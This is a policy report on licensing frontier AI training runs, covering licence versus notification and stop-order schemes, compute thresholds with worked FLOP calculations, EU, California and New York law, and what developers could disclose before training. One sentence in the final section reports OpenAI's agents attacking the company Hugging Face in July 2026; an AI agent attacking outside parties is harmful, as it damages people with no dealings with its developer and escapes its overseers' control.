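# Licensing frontier AI training runs: what regulators would need to know and how they could find out

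## Training runs, licences and other forms of approval

Under proposals to license frontier AI training, a company would need permission from a public authority before it trains, or before it releases, a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of what AI systems can currently do. Governments already require permission in advance for air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Supporters of licensing think a frontier model could do so much harm that fines and lawsuits afterwards would be a poor remedy. Opponents worry that licensing would entrench the few companies able to afford it and write immature safety methods into law.

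Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to require a general licence to train a model. Several bills before Congress would go some way towards requiring one, but in November 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring judged in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* that divided government left the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. People also use "licensing" loosely, for arrangements that place quite different demands on developers and authorities. Knowing the order in which a company builds a model helps to tell these arrangements apart.

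### How a frontier model is made

To train a frontier model, a developer first needs thousands of specialised chips, wired together in a data centre. Smith (2024) points out in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that many developers rent these chips from a cloud company or get them through a partnership with a firm such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. So one company may own the chips while another trains the model.

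The next stage is pretraining. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program goes through an enormous collection of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the developer has a base model, which encodes a great deal about language, code and the world but can only continue the text it is given.

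Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during the run so that they can resume it after a hardware failure. Each checkpoint is itself a model that staff can test or train further and that a thief can steal.

Post-training turns the base model into something useful. The developer may first train it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training affects how the model behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a weapon, and can also make it more capable. An authority that tests only the base model might therefore be testing a much weaker model than the one the developer ends up with.

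The usual measure of how much training a model has had is the number of arithmetic operations the computers performed, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (FLOP is an amount; FLOP per second is a speed.) For pretraining there is a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

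Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer has 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they do 8 × 10¹⁸ per second, and the run lasts 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

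The term "training run" suggests one long computation with a start and a finish, which describes pretraining fairly well but post-training poorly. Because a base model is expensive and reusable, developers put it through repeated rounds of post-training, sometimes from different checkpoints and sometimes in parallel. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, made its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to a base model it had published the month before. "Frontier training run" therefore refers here to all the computation that produces or substantially improves a frontier model, including post-training.

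A company's staff usually use a new model, for example to write code or help with research, before anyone outside the company can. This is called internal deployment. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that internal use and testing by paid crowdworkers blur the line between developing a model and deploying it. The company can then release the model as a chatbot, offer it through an interface to which other companies' software sends requests, or publish its weights, after which anyone can copy and modify it.

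Anderljung and colleagues list several ways a model can become more capable after release, including further training on specialised data, access to tools such as a search engine, and better prompts. For example, users found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers without any change to the weights.

### What makes a permission a licence

In this report, a licence is a legally required permission for an activity, which an authority grants on evidence and can later revoke. If a company may proceed without the permission, the scheme is voluntary certification. If the authority must accept every properly completed form, the scheme is a register. If nobody can revoke an approval, the authority cannot correct a mistaken decision or respond as the product changes.

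Governments have several other instruments, and it is easy to mistake them for licences.

| Instrument | Who acts first | Who has to show what | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer applies | The developer shows that it meets the conditions | The activity stays unlawful |
| Registration | The developer enters itself on a register | The developer gives true and complete details | The activity goes ahead |
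| Notification | The developer reports an activity | The developer gives true and complete details | The activity goes ahead |
| Audit | The auditor, on a schedule or on suspicion | The auditor shows a breach, using records the developer must open | The activity continues |
| Release review | The developer hands over a finished model | The government's testers look for a danger | The developer may release, unless the law makes release depend on a pass |
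| Emergency stop order | The authority | The authority shows a danger | The activity continues |

The burden of proof probably matters most here. Smith describes the science of AI evaluation as very much in its infancy, and when tests are often inconclusive, a lot depends on which side has to prove its case. Under a licence, an inconclusive test means that the developer has not made its case and may not proceed, whereas under a stop order the authority would have no grounds to intervene on the same result.

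A legislature can decide what happens if the authority doesn't respond. It can provide that an application counts as granted after a set number of days, or it can attach a waiting period to a notification. Under American merger control, the companies notify the government, wait (usually 30 days), and may then complete the deal unless the government goes to court. A similar AI law might feel like licensing to a developer in a hurry, but the authority would have to make the case for stopping a training run.

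Registration records who a company is, while notification reports an event, such as the start of a training run. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used notification. It called for reports on next-generation models and large computing clusters, but these reports gave the government no power to refuse a training run.

Audits can stand alone or support a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, auditors would hold licences but developers would not. The largest developers would undergo continuing assessment by licensed "independent verification organizations", according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

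In a release review, the government examines a finished model before it reaches outside users. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for this, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would require federal testing of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for non-compliance, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. If a law went further and forbade release until the model had passed, the review would be a release licence.

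Stop orders require the government to act and to justify its action. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, but only on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Provisional orders would lapse after about 45 days, and final ones would generally last up to 90 days unless renewed, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The developer could therefore continue until the Secretary acted, and could resume when the order expired unless the Secretary acted again. A draft bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would set a higher bar by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. All of these powers depend on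 somebody being technically able to switch the model off. Another bill of July 2026 would require developers to maintain that ability, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

### The proposals of 2023

Licensing became a prominent proposal in Washington on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new federal body that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and have the power to revoke licences and enforce safety standards, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The wording leaves unclear whether an "effort" is a company, a training run or a product. Altman did not press the idea for long. His Senate testimony of May 2025 emphasised innovation and continuing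 to do what had worked, and Fortune (2025) judged it very different from his earlier appearance.

The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation that September (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal). It calls for a "licensing regime" under which companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to "register" with an independent oversight body. The senators seem to have meant a licence rather than simple registration, and one attached mainly to the company, because the framework makes the licence conditional on programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and would let the body audit companies that seek one. The licensing regime would also extend beyond frontier models to models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

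Anderljung and colleagues discussed the idea more fully in the same year. They proposed three building blocks for regulation: processes for setting safety standards, visibility for regulators into what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. Licensing is one of the compliance mechanisms, alongside self-certification and penalties after the fact. For visibility, they list voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They reason that a regulator who does not understand the technology and the companies is likely to choose the wrong things to regulate or write poor rules for the right ones.

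The authors thought governments could consider improving visibility straight away, but they reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. A licensing office also seems hard to run without reporting, because it would learn about a training run from the applicant and might not learn about it at all if the company never applied.

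In a summary of the paper under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager said it was an open question whether licensing was warranted or feasible at the time. They also pointed out that some of the paper's authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and said it was healthy for readers to be suspicious for that reason.

### What a licence attaches to

Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation writing for the legal publication Lawfare, described a separate licence for each stage of production. In his example Microsoft, which owns the computers, would hold a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a model in one of the approved centres, and then for a deployment licence to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also described two simpler designs. A developer could get one licence before work begins and keep it by meeting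 conditions until release. Or the law could require a licence only for release, but base it on how safely and securely the developer had trained the model.

At the middle stage, the authority can license either the activity or the entity, as Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote. A developer licence would rest on lasting features of the company, such as its security and its procedures for assessing risk, while a training-run licence would rest on the plan for one model. A licence could therefore cover a data centre, a developer, a training run or a release.

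Approval at release is familiar because it resembles the way medicines reach the market. The argument for requiring approval earlier is that some of the harm can happen before release. Smith gives the example of a rival state stealing a model from a poorly secured data centre as soon as the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues add that a company may never intend to release a model widely and may instead use it in-house to produce things it then sells. They acknowledge that approval at the development stage is less common, but cite precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, undergo security assessments and submit to inspections.

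The same paper acknowledges that licences for development could burden small entrants, for which it suggests subsidies, and could hinder safety research itself. The aircraft comparison is also imperfect, because an inspector can examine an experimental aircraft before its first flight, whereas at the start of pretraining there is no model yet, only a plan and a set of random weights.

There is still confusion about whether approval is required for training or for deployment. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist and then require approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Two months later Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission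 to Train AI Models*, described the same bill as a permit system for working on advanced AI. Under the first description, a developer could train a model without approval once the pause ends and would need approval only to deploy it, whereas under the second it would need approval before it starts training.

### One developer, several permissions

Suppose a company called Aldermere rents 20,000 chips from a cloud provider and does the pretraining run calculated above, which uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 87 days. It then improves the base model in three rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and taking about 22 days on the same chips at the same speed. Its staff then use the model for three months before the company releases it.

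| Date | What Aldermere does | Permission that would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 February | Prepares the chips and the data | Data-centre licence (the cloud provider holds it); developer licence (Aldermere holds it) |
| 1 February | Starts pretraining | Training-run licence |
| 1 May, late May, mid-June | Starts each round of reinforcement learning | A further training-run licence, if the law treats each round as a new run |
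| 6 July | Puts the model to work internally | None of the four, unless the conditions of an earlier licence cover internal use |
| 6 October | Releases the model | Release licence |
| December | Replaces the model with an improved version | A new or amended release licence, if the law covers updates |

The first difficulty arises on 1 May. If a single training-run licence covers everything done to the model, the authority already made its decision in January, perhaps before Aldermere had settled on the tasks for reinforcement learning. If each round needs its own licence, Aldermere must apply four times in five months, and any delay at the authority leaves 20,000 rented chips idle. The definition of a training run also affects whether the law applies to Aldermere at all. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that 10²⁶ FLOP was perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model.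 None of Aldermere's runs comes near that figure alone, but the four add up to 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold at that figure would cover the company only if the law counts the runs together.

From 6 July to 6 October Aldermere has a finished model in daily use inside the company, and a scheme of release licences alone would not have required it to report the model to anyone. Smith's retroactive conditions would help somewhat, because Aldermere would know in February that it must secure its checkpoints properly to get a release licence in October. But the authority would not examine the matter until October, when it could refuse the release but could do nothing about a theft in May or whatever the model had done inside the company over the summer. A developer licence gives the authority more leverage during those months because it can threaten to revoke the licence at any time. The law would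 still have to specify whether losing the licence obliges Aldermere to stop using a model it already has or only to stop training new ones.

Under a system of notification and stop orders instead of licences, Aldermere would send a notice in January and begin training on 1 February, even if the authority had not read the notice. The authority could order a halt at any later date if it had grounds. Those grounds would most likely emerge during reinforcement learning or internal use, so if the law required only one notice at the start, the authority would have little information on which to base an order.

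The December update raises the question of what the authority approved in October. If the release licence covers one set of weights, every improved version needs a new decision, and developers release improved versions often. If it covers any version sold under the product's name, Aldermere could run another round of reinforcement learning on the same base model and release the result to customers without further approval.

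## Which training runs would need a licence

A licensing law needs to define the training runs it covers in a way that developers and the authority can apply before training starts. Existing laws in the EU, California and New York use the amount of computation that goes into a model, what the model can do, and the size of its developer to decide who must publish safety documents, assess risks or report incidents. None of these laws requires a licence to train, but a licensing law could borrow their definitions. Mistakes at the boundary would then have more serious consequences, because a company just inside it might have to leave its chips idle while it waited for a decision, and a company just outside it could train without permission.

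### The thresholds in current law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* (text current to July 2026) puts a model in this class if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

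California's law, SB 53, sets a higher threshold. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), reinforcement learning or other material modification. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to and intends to use that much computing power. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and carry most of the duties.

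New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the amended text from the New York State Senate contains nearly identical definitions. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used spending instead of revenue. It also covered distillation, which means using a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The legislature dropped both features in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

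| Law | Training compute | Capability | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP | High-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision | No test |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | No test | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Above 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or distillation at a cost above $5 million | No test | More than $100 million spent in total on computing for frontier models |
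| New York RAISE Act, March 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations | No test | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties |

### Counting the operations

A developer can calculate pretraining compute in advance because it chooses the size of the model and the amount of data before it starts. In symbols, the rule of thumb given earlier is C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

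C = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This model's training compute is well above the EU threshold and about a third of the American one. It passes the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through pretraining.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, N counts only the parameters used for each token. If the model above has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 400 billion for any one token, the answer is still 3.6 × 10²⁵. Using the total would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ and wrongly put the model over the threshold in California and New York.

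Reinforcement learning fits the formula less neatly. The model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and is then trained on them, which takes about six. Suppose a model generates 21 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on all of them. Generation takes 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training takes 5.0 × 10²⁵. With pretraining, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁶, just over California's threshold, but it falls to 8.6 × 10²⁵ if generation doesn't count. California's definition includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably covers generation, though the text is ambiguous.

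It is similarly unclear who counts as a frontier developer when one company improves another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads weights that took 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and adds 6 × 10²⁴ of its own. The total passes 10²⁶, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the start-up has used only about 6 per cent of the total. The company that trained the original model also used less than 10²⁶. On one reading, then, the result is a frontier model but neither company is a frontier developer. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law applies to them.

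### Why a fixed line decays

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, for example through better data and model designs. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a result that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. About a month after that, the computation needed falls below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The threefold annual figure is rounded, and the estimate behind it has a wide range. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. After two years, matching the result of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slow end and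 3.6 × 10²⁴ at the fast end. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain appears only at large scale and that small models have improved far more slowly. Both papers measure how well models predict text, so they leave out much of what post-training adds.

Legislators anticipated some of this. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware, but in July 2026 it was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions in the state's law by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

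It is less obvious which way the line should move, because that depends on the purpose of licensing. Regulators have to lower it as efficiency improves if they want to catch every model above a certain level of danger, but raise it as the leading companies spend more if they want to catch only the most advanced models. The European and Californian provisions lean towards the second purpose, since the EU's threshold is supposed to "reflect the state of the art" and California's definition is supposed to apply to models "at the frontier". Yet a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when a better model comes out, unless defences have improved. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. A falling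 line brings a licensing authority more applicants every year, many of them small, while a rising line eventually lets anyone reproduce an older dangerous model without a licence.

### Capability that pretraining compute does not measure

Even a threshold that tracked efficiency perfectly would miss capability gained outside pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that nearly every major AI regulation then in force or in draft was based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress. He thought this assumption was failing as companies turned to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. He relied partly on press reports that the latest big pretraining runs had disappointed, and he noted that people disagreed about this. The objection to pretraining thresholds holds even if larger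 pretraining runs still improve models, as long as developers can also improve them in other ways.

California and New York count reinforcement learning towards total training compute. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than one used for pretraining. DeepSeek estimated that the reinforcement learning behind R1 cost about $294,000, compared with more than $5 million for training the base model. R1 was far better at mathematics than the base model, but a compute threshold would barely distinguish the two.

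A model distilled from a larger one can fall below the compute threshold even if the larger model is far above it. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of New York's threshold of 10²⁶. The December 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have covered a distilled model of this size if the computing cost more than $5 million. Since the amendment, such a model appears to be covered only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP.

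Developers can also have a model do more computation when someone uses it. A model with 400 billion active parameters performs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many. The longer answer may be much better, but training compute is the same in both cases. Caputo thought the phrase about cumulative training compute in Article 51 would have to be read very broadly to cover this extra computation. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) recognises the general problem, noting that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps).

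One response is to set several thresholds and cover any model that meets at least one of them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) suggested 10²⁶ FLOP, 10¹⁴ training tokens or 10¹² active parameters. It added a much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on data from high-risk fields, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, or shown to make harm in those fields easier. Training a model with 10¹² active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model would fall below the compute threshold but qualify by size. The small distilled model above would qualify if somebody showed that it was dangerous in one of the high-risk fields. The paper proposed these numbers for a register and recommended keeping licensing out of it. If they triggered a licence instead, the 10²³ FLOP threshold might also cover many useful biology tools.

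### Thresholds based on capability

Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, so a law could base the licence requirement on capability directly. It could then treat two models trained with the same compute differently if only one was dangerous, and a distilled model would not be exempt just because training it took little compute.

A capability threshold can't decide whether a company needs a licence to begin pretraining, because there is nothing to measure yet. Caputo describes how developers can forecast a model's average prediction error from its compute and data, but particular abilities sometimes appear that nobody predicted. A capability threshold could decide whether training may continue past a checkpoint, or whether staff may use the finished model. The EU considers capability at a late stage, when a company contests the presumption or the Commission designates a model.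 So does the voluntary American release review under Executive Order 14409, whose cyber threshold is classified.

Developers can also influence the results of capability tests. If a high score brings a licensing requirement, a company gains by testing briefly or using weak methods. It has less room to understate the compute used in a training run. McKernon and colleagues judged in 2024 that capability tests were not yet good enough to decide which models to register, and chose compute, data and size as substitutes until the tests improved. Using compute this way still seems reasonable, because it can bring a developer to the authority's attention before there is anything to test, and the authority can relax or tighten the requirements after later tests.

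### Thresholds based on the developer

An authority can usually find out more easily how much money a company makes than how many operations its computers have performed. Revenue is also known before a training run begins, and a rule based on the company can cover all its models, including those it never releases. A revenue test alone would also cover large companies that don't train frontier models, such as supermarkets, so California and New York combine it with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

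Revenue is a poor guide to what a young company can do. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a model as large as anyone's. California would treat it as a frontier developer with the lighter duties, and a licensing law that applied only to large frontier developers would not cover it. Such a law would also leave out small teams that distil or improve existing models.

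New York's original spending test would have covered the rich start-up, but a spending threshold covers fewer and fewer models of a given size as computing gets cheaper. Aldermere, the invented company from the previous section, used 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and reinforcement learning together, which takes about 73 million chip-hours at the assumed speeds. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the bill is $146 million and the model is above the $100 million threshold. At $1.30 an hour, the bill is $95 million and the law would not cover the same model.

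When California's Department of Technology reviews the thresholds, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Revenue does fairly well on all three, though private companies don't always publish their accounts. Planned compute is known early and simple to calculate, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Capability does badly on all three, even though it is closest to what the law is meant to control.

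### Who tells the authority?

The authority still has to find out which companies the definition covers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that this can be circular when a company uses a model only internally. A regulator normally establishes that a company is within its jurisdiction before it demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. To establish jurisdiction over an internal model, the regulator would need to know its training compute, capabilities and uses, but it may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the company is covered.

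Kwon and Casper's clearest example is Senator Hawley's bill of September 2025, which would require developers of covered models to hand over code, training data and even weights on request. But officials would need to know which developers to ask, and the ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a highly capable model internally for years, in breach of the bill, unless an employee reported it or the company released it. They are writing about internal use, but the problem is at least as serious for a training licence, because every model is internal while its developer is training it.

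A legislature can fix part of this problem in how it drafts the law. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), the US Supreme Court let the Secretary of Labor obtain a company's payroll records before she had established that the law covered the plants concerned. An AI law could likewise let the authority question anyone the law might cover. This would help less with a company the authority has never heard of than with one such as OpenAI, which is known to be training large models.

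The simplest remedy is to make developers identify themselves, since each knows its own figures. California has no registration requirement and, according to Kwon and Casper, assumes that regulators will identify the covered developers independently. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to write a memorandum recording how they have classified each model, their computing assumptions and their affiliates' revenue. This memorandum would be very useful to an authority, but a company that decides it is not covered has no reason to send it. A licensing law could require anyone who plans a run above a tenth of the licensing threshold to file the calculation. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model would have to file but would not need a licence. The authority could then question borderline cases, though a developer willing to hide a run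 would presumably not file either.

New York has gone further than California and requires registration. From 1 January 2027 no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and some contacts. The statement does not have to list the company's models or their training compute, although the state office that runs the register can ask for more. As Kwon and Casper point out, such a register identifies developers without revealing what they have built. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue of any company the rule covers. Other penalties may apply, but when the registration portal opened, a state spokesperson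 declined to explain how the state would enforce the rule against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The public list of registered companies may be more useful than the fine, because employees, rivals and journalists can notice who is missing.

The register of models that McKernon and colleagues propose would give the authority more information, including each model's compute, data and size. Other businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it, which would give developers a commercial reason to register, but only if they want outside customers. The proposal requires registration before public deployment, partly because information is less reliable early in development. A licence for training runs would require registration much sooner, based on estimates instead of final figures.

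Reports from the companies that own the chips are the most promising way to avoid the circularity, because they don't depend on the developer's account of what it is training. A cloud provider knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long. President Biden's revoked order had a reporting threshold for data centres with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, as Caputo notes. If each of Aldermere's 20,000 chips has a theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵, the cluster reaches 2 × 10¹⁹, a fifth of that threshold, yet in about five months it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold for chip owners would therefore have to be based on how long a customer uses the chips as well as how fast they are.

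The provider would also struggle to tell training from other work, since a customer renting many chips might be using them to run a popular chatbot. A developer could divide its run among several providers or rent chips abroad. Some developers, such as Google, own their data centres, so the law would need to require them to report on themselves, or regulators would need to get the information from the manufacturers that sold them the chips.

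## What an authority would need to know before training begins

Before licensing a training run, an authority has to decide whether the run is safe enough to start under the conditions the developer proposes. There is no model to test yet, so the authority has to rely on a forecast of what the run will produce and on facts about how and where the developer will carry it out.

Most of what the authority needs to know falls under four questions: what the model will probably be able to do, what it may tend to do when it has a choice, what safeguards and security will surround it, and whom it could harm before anyone can intervene. The answers depend on one another. A model that can break into computer networks may be tolerable in a cluster with no internet connection, while a weaker model with internet access may not be. Those at risk include people and companies that have no dealings with the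 developer, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### What a developer could disclose

The companies already have many of the relevant facts. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight things a developer could disclose before a frontier run and discusses how useful and how sensitive each one is. The paper is about the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, but a licence application could ask for the same items. The last column below is a rough judgement based on who else would know the truth.

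| Item | What it helps to establish | Who already knows | Sensitivity | Could a false answer go unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Capability, roughly; how long others have to prepare | Developer, chip owner | Rivals could infer release dates and costs | Not easily for the start; the end can slip for honest reasons |
| Planned compute | Capability | Developer; the chip owner can estimate it | Hints at costs and performance | Yes, if the developer omits later rounds or a second cluster |
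| Pretraining data | Capability in fields such as biology; risk of tampering | Developer | High, because of trade secrets and copyright claims | Yes, unless someone inspects the data |
| Expected capability, and whether it nears a risk threshold | Capability | Developer, if it makes forecasts | Useful to rivals | Yes, because an honest forecast can also be wrong |
| Plan for monitoring the run | Behaviour; time to intervene | Developer | Details could expose weak points | Yes, until the run starts |
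| Location, owner, energy source and size of the cluster | Safeguards; upper limit on compute | Developer, chip owner, power supplier | Hints at costs; may help attackers | Not easily for a large site |
| Physical, staff and computer security | Safeguards; risk of theft | Developer, chip owner | Very high in detail | Yes, until someone tests it |
| Evaluators, their resources and their time | Quality of later evidence about capability and behaviour | Developer, evaluators | Low | Not easily, because the authority can ask the evaluators |

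Belfield argues that disclosure would add little work, because companies already have all this information and the paperwork would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. This seems right for the dates, the cluster and the planned compute, but less convincing for expected capability, because a company's forecast may be unreliable.

He also suggests comparing the dates, compute, data and expected capability with one another. Suppose Aldermere, the invented company from earlier sections, applies to train a successor to its first model. The new model will use 1 trillion weights for each token and train on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Aldermere's new cluster has 60,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so pretraining should last 87 days. If Aldermere has booked the cluster for 150 days, it could do 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The authority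 would want to know what the other 1.3 × 10²⁶ is for, though the reason may be innocent, such as reinforcement learning or time lost to hardware failures.

A comparison like this catches figures that contradict each other. It would not catch a developer that understated all of them in proportion, although a large cluster is hard to hide. It also reveals little about what is in the data. If a thousandth of Aldermere's 30 trillion tokens came from specialised biology, those 30 billion tokens might considerably affect how well the model could answer questions about pathogens, but the total would not show that they were there.

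Security is easier to establish in advance, since the buildings, staff and computer systems exist before the run. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, and an authority could require one of them. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company then met the third level, at which a company could probably stop theft by criminal gangs and its own disloyal employees. The top level is supposed to withstand the most capable states.

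A developer can also delay a run until its security is better. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from his essay in which he says the main reason was to allow time to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model (how reliably it does what its developer intends), and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic set the standard and decided for itself when it would meet it. Under a licence, the authority would need to see both the standard and the evidence that the developer had met it.

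The evaluators, the last item on Belfield's list, affect how much the authority can learn later. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026. One assessor, Apollo Research, planned to place a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to selected checkpoints and training data. An application could state the team size, duration and access for a planned run, and the authority could ask whether the people and time were enough.

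Belfield's list has less detail about what happens after pretraining. It covers pretraining data but not specifically the tasks the model will attempt in reinforcement learning, the graders that will score it, or the tools and network connections it will have. These details matter a great deal in 2026 because developers now train models to act as agents, which run programs and use other computers. An authority would probably need to ask about them, and about who can stop the run and how quickly.

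### Forecasting what the model will be able to do

Developers forecast a large model's performance by training much smaller ones and extending the trend. The method works best for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69.

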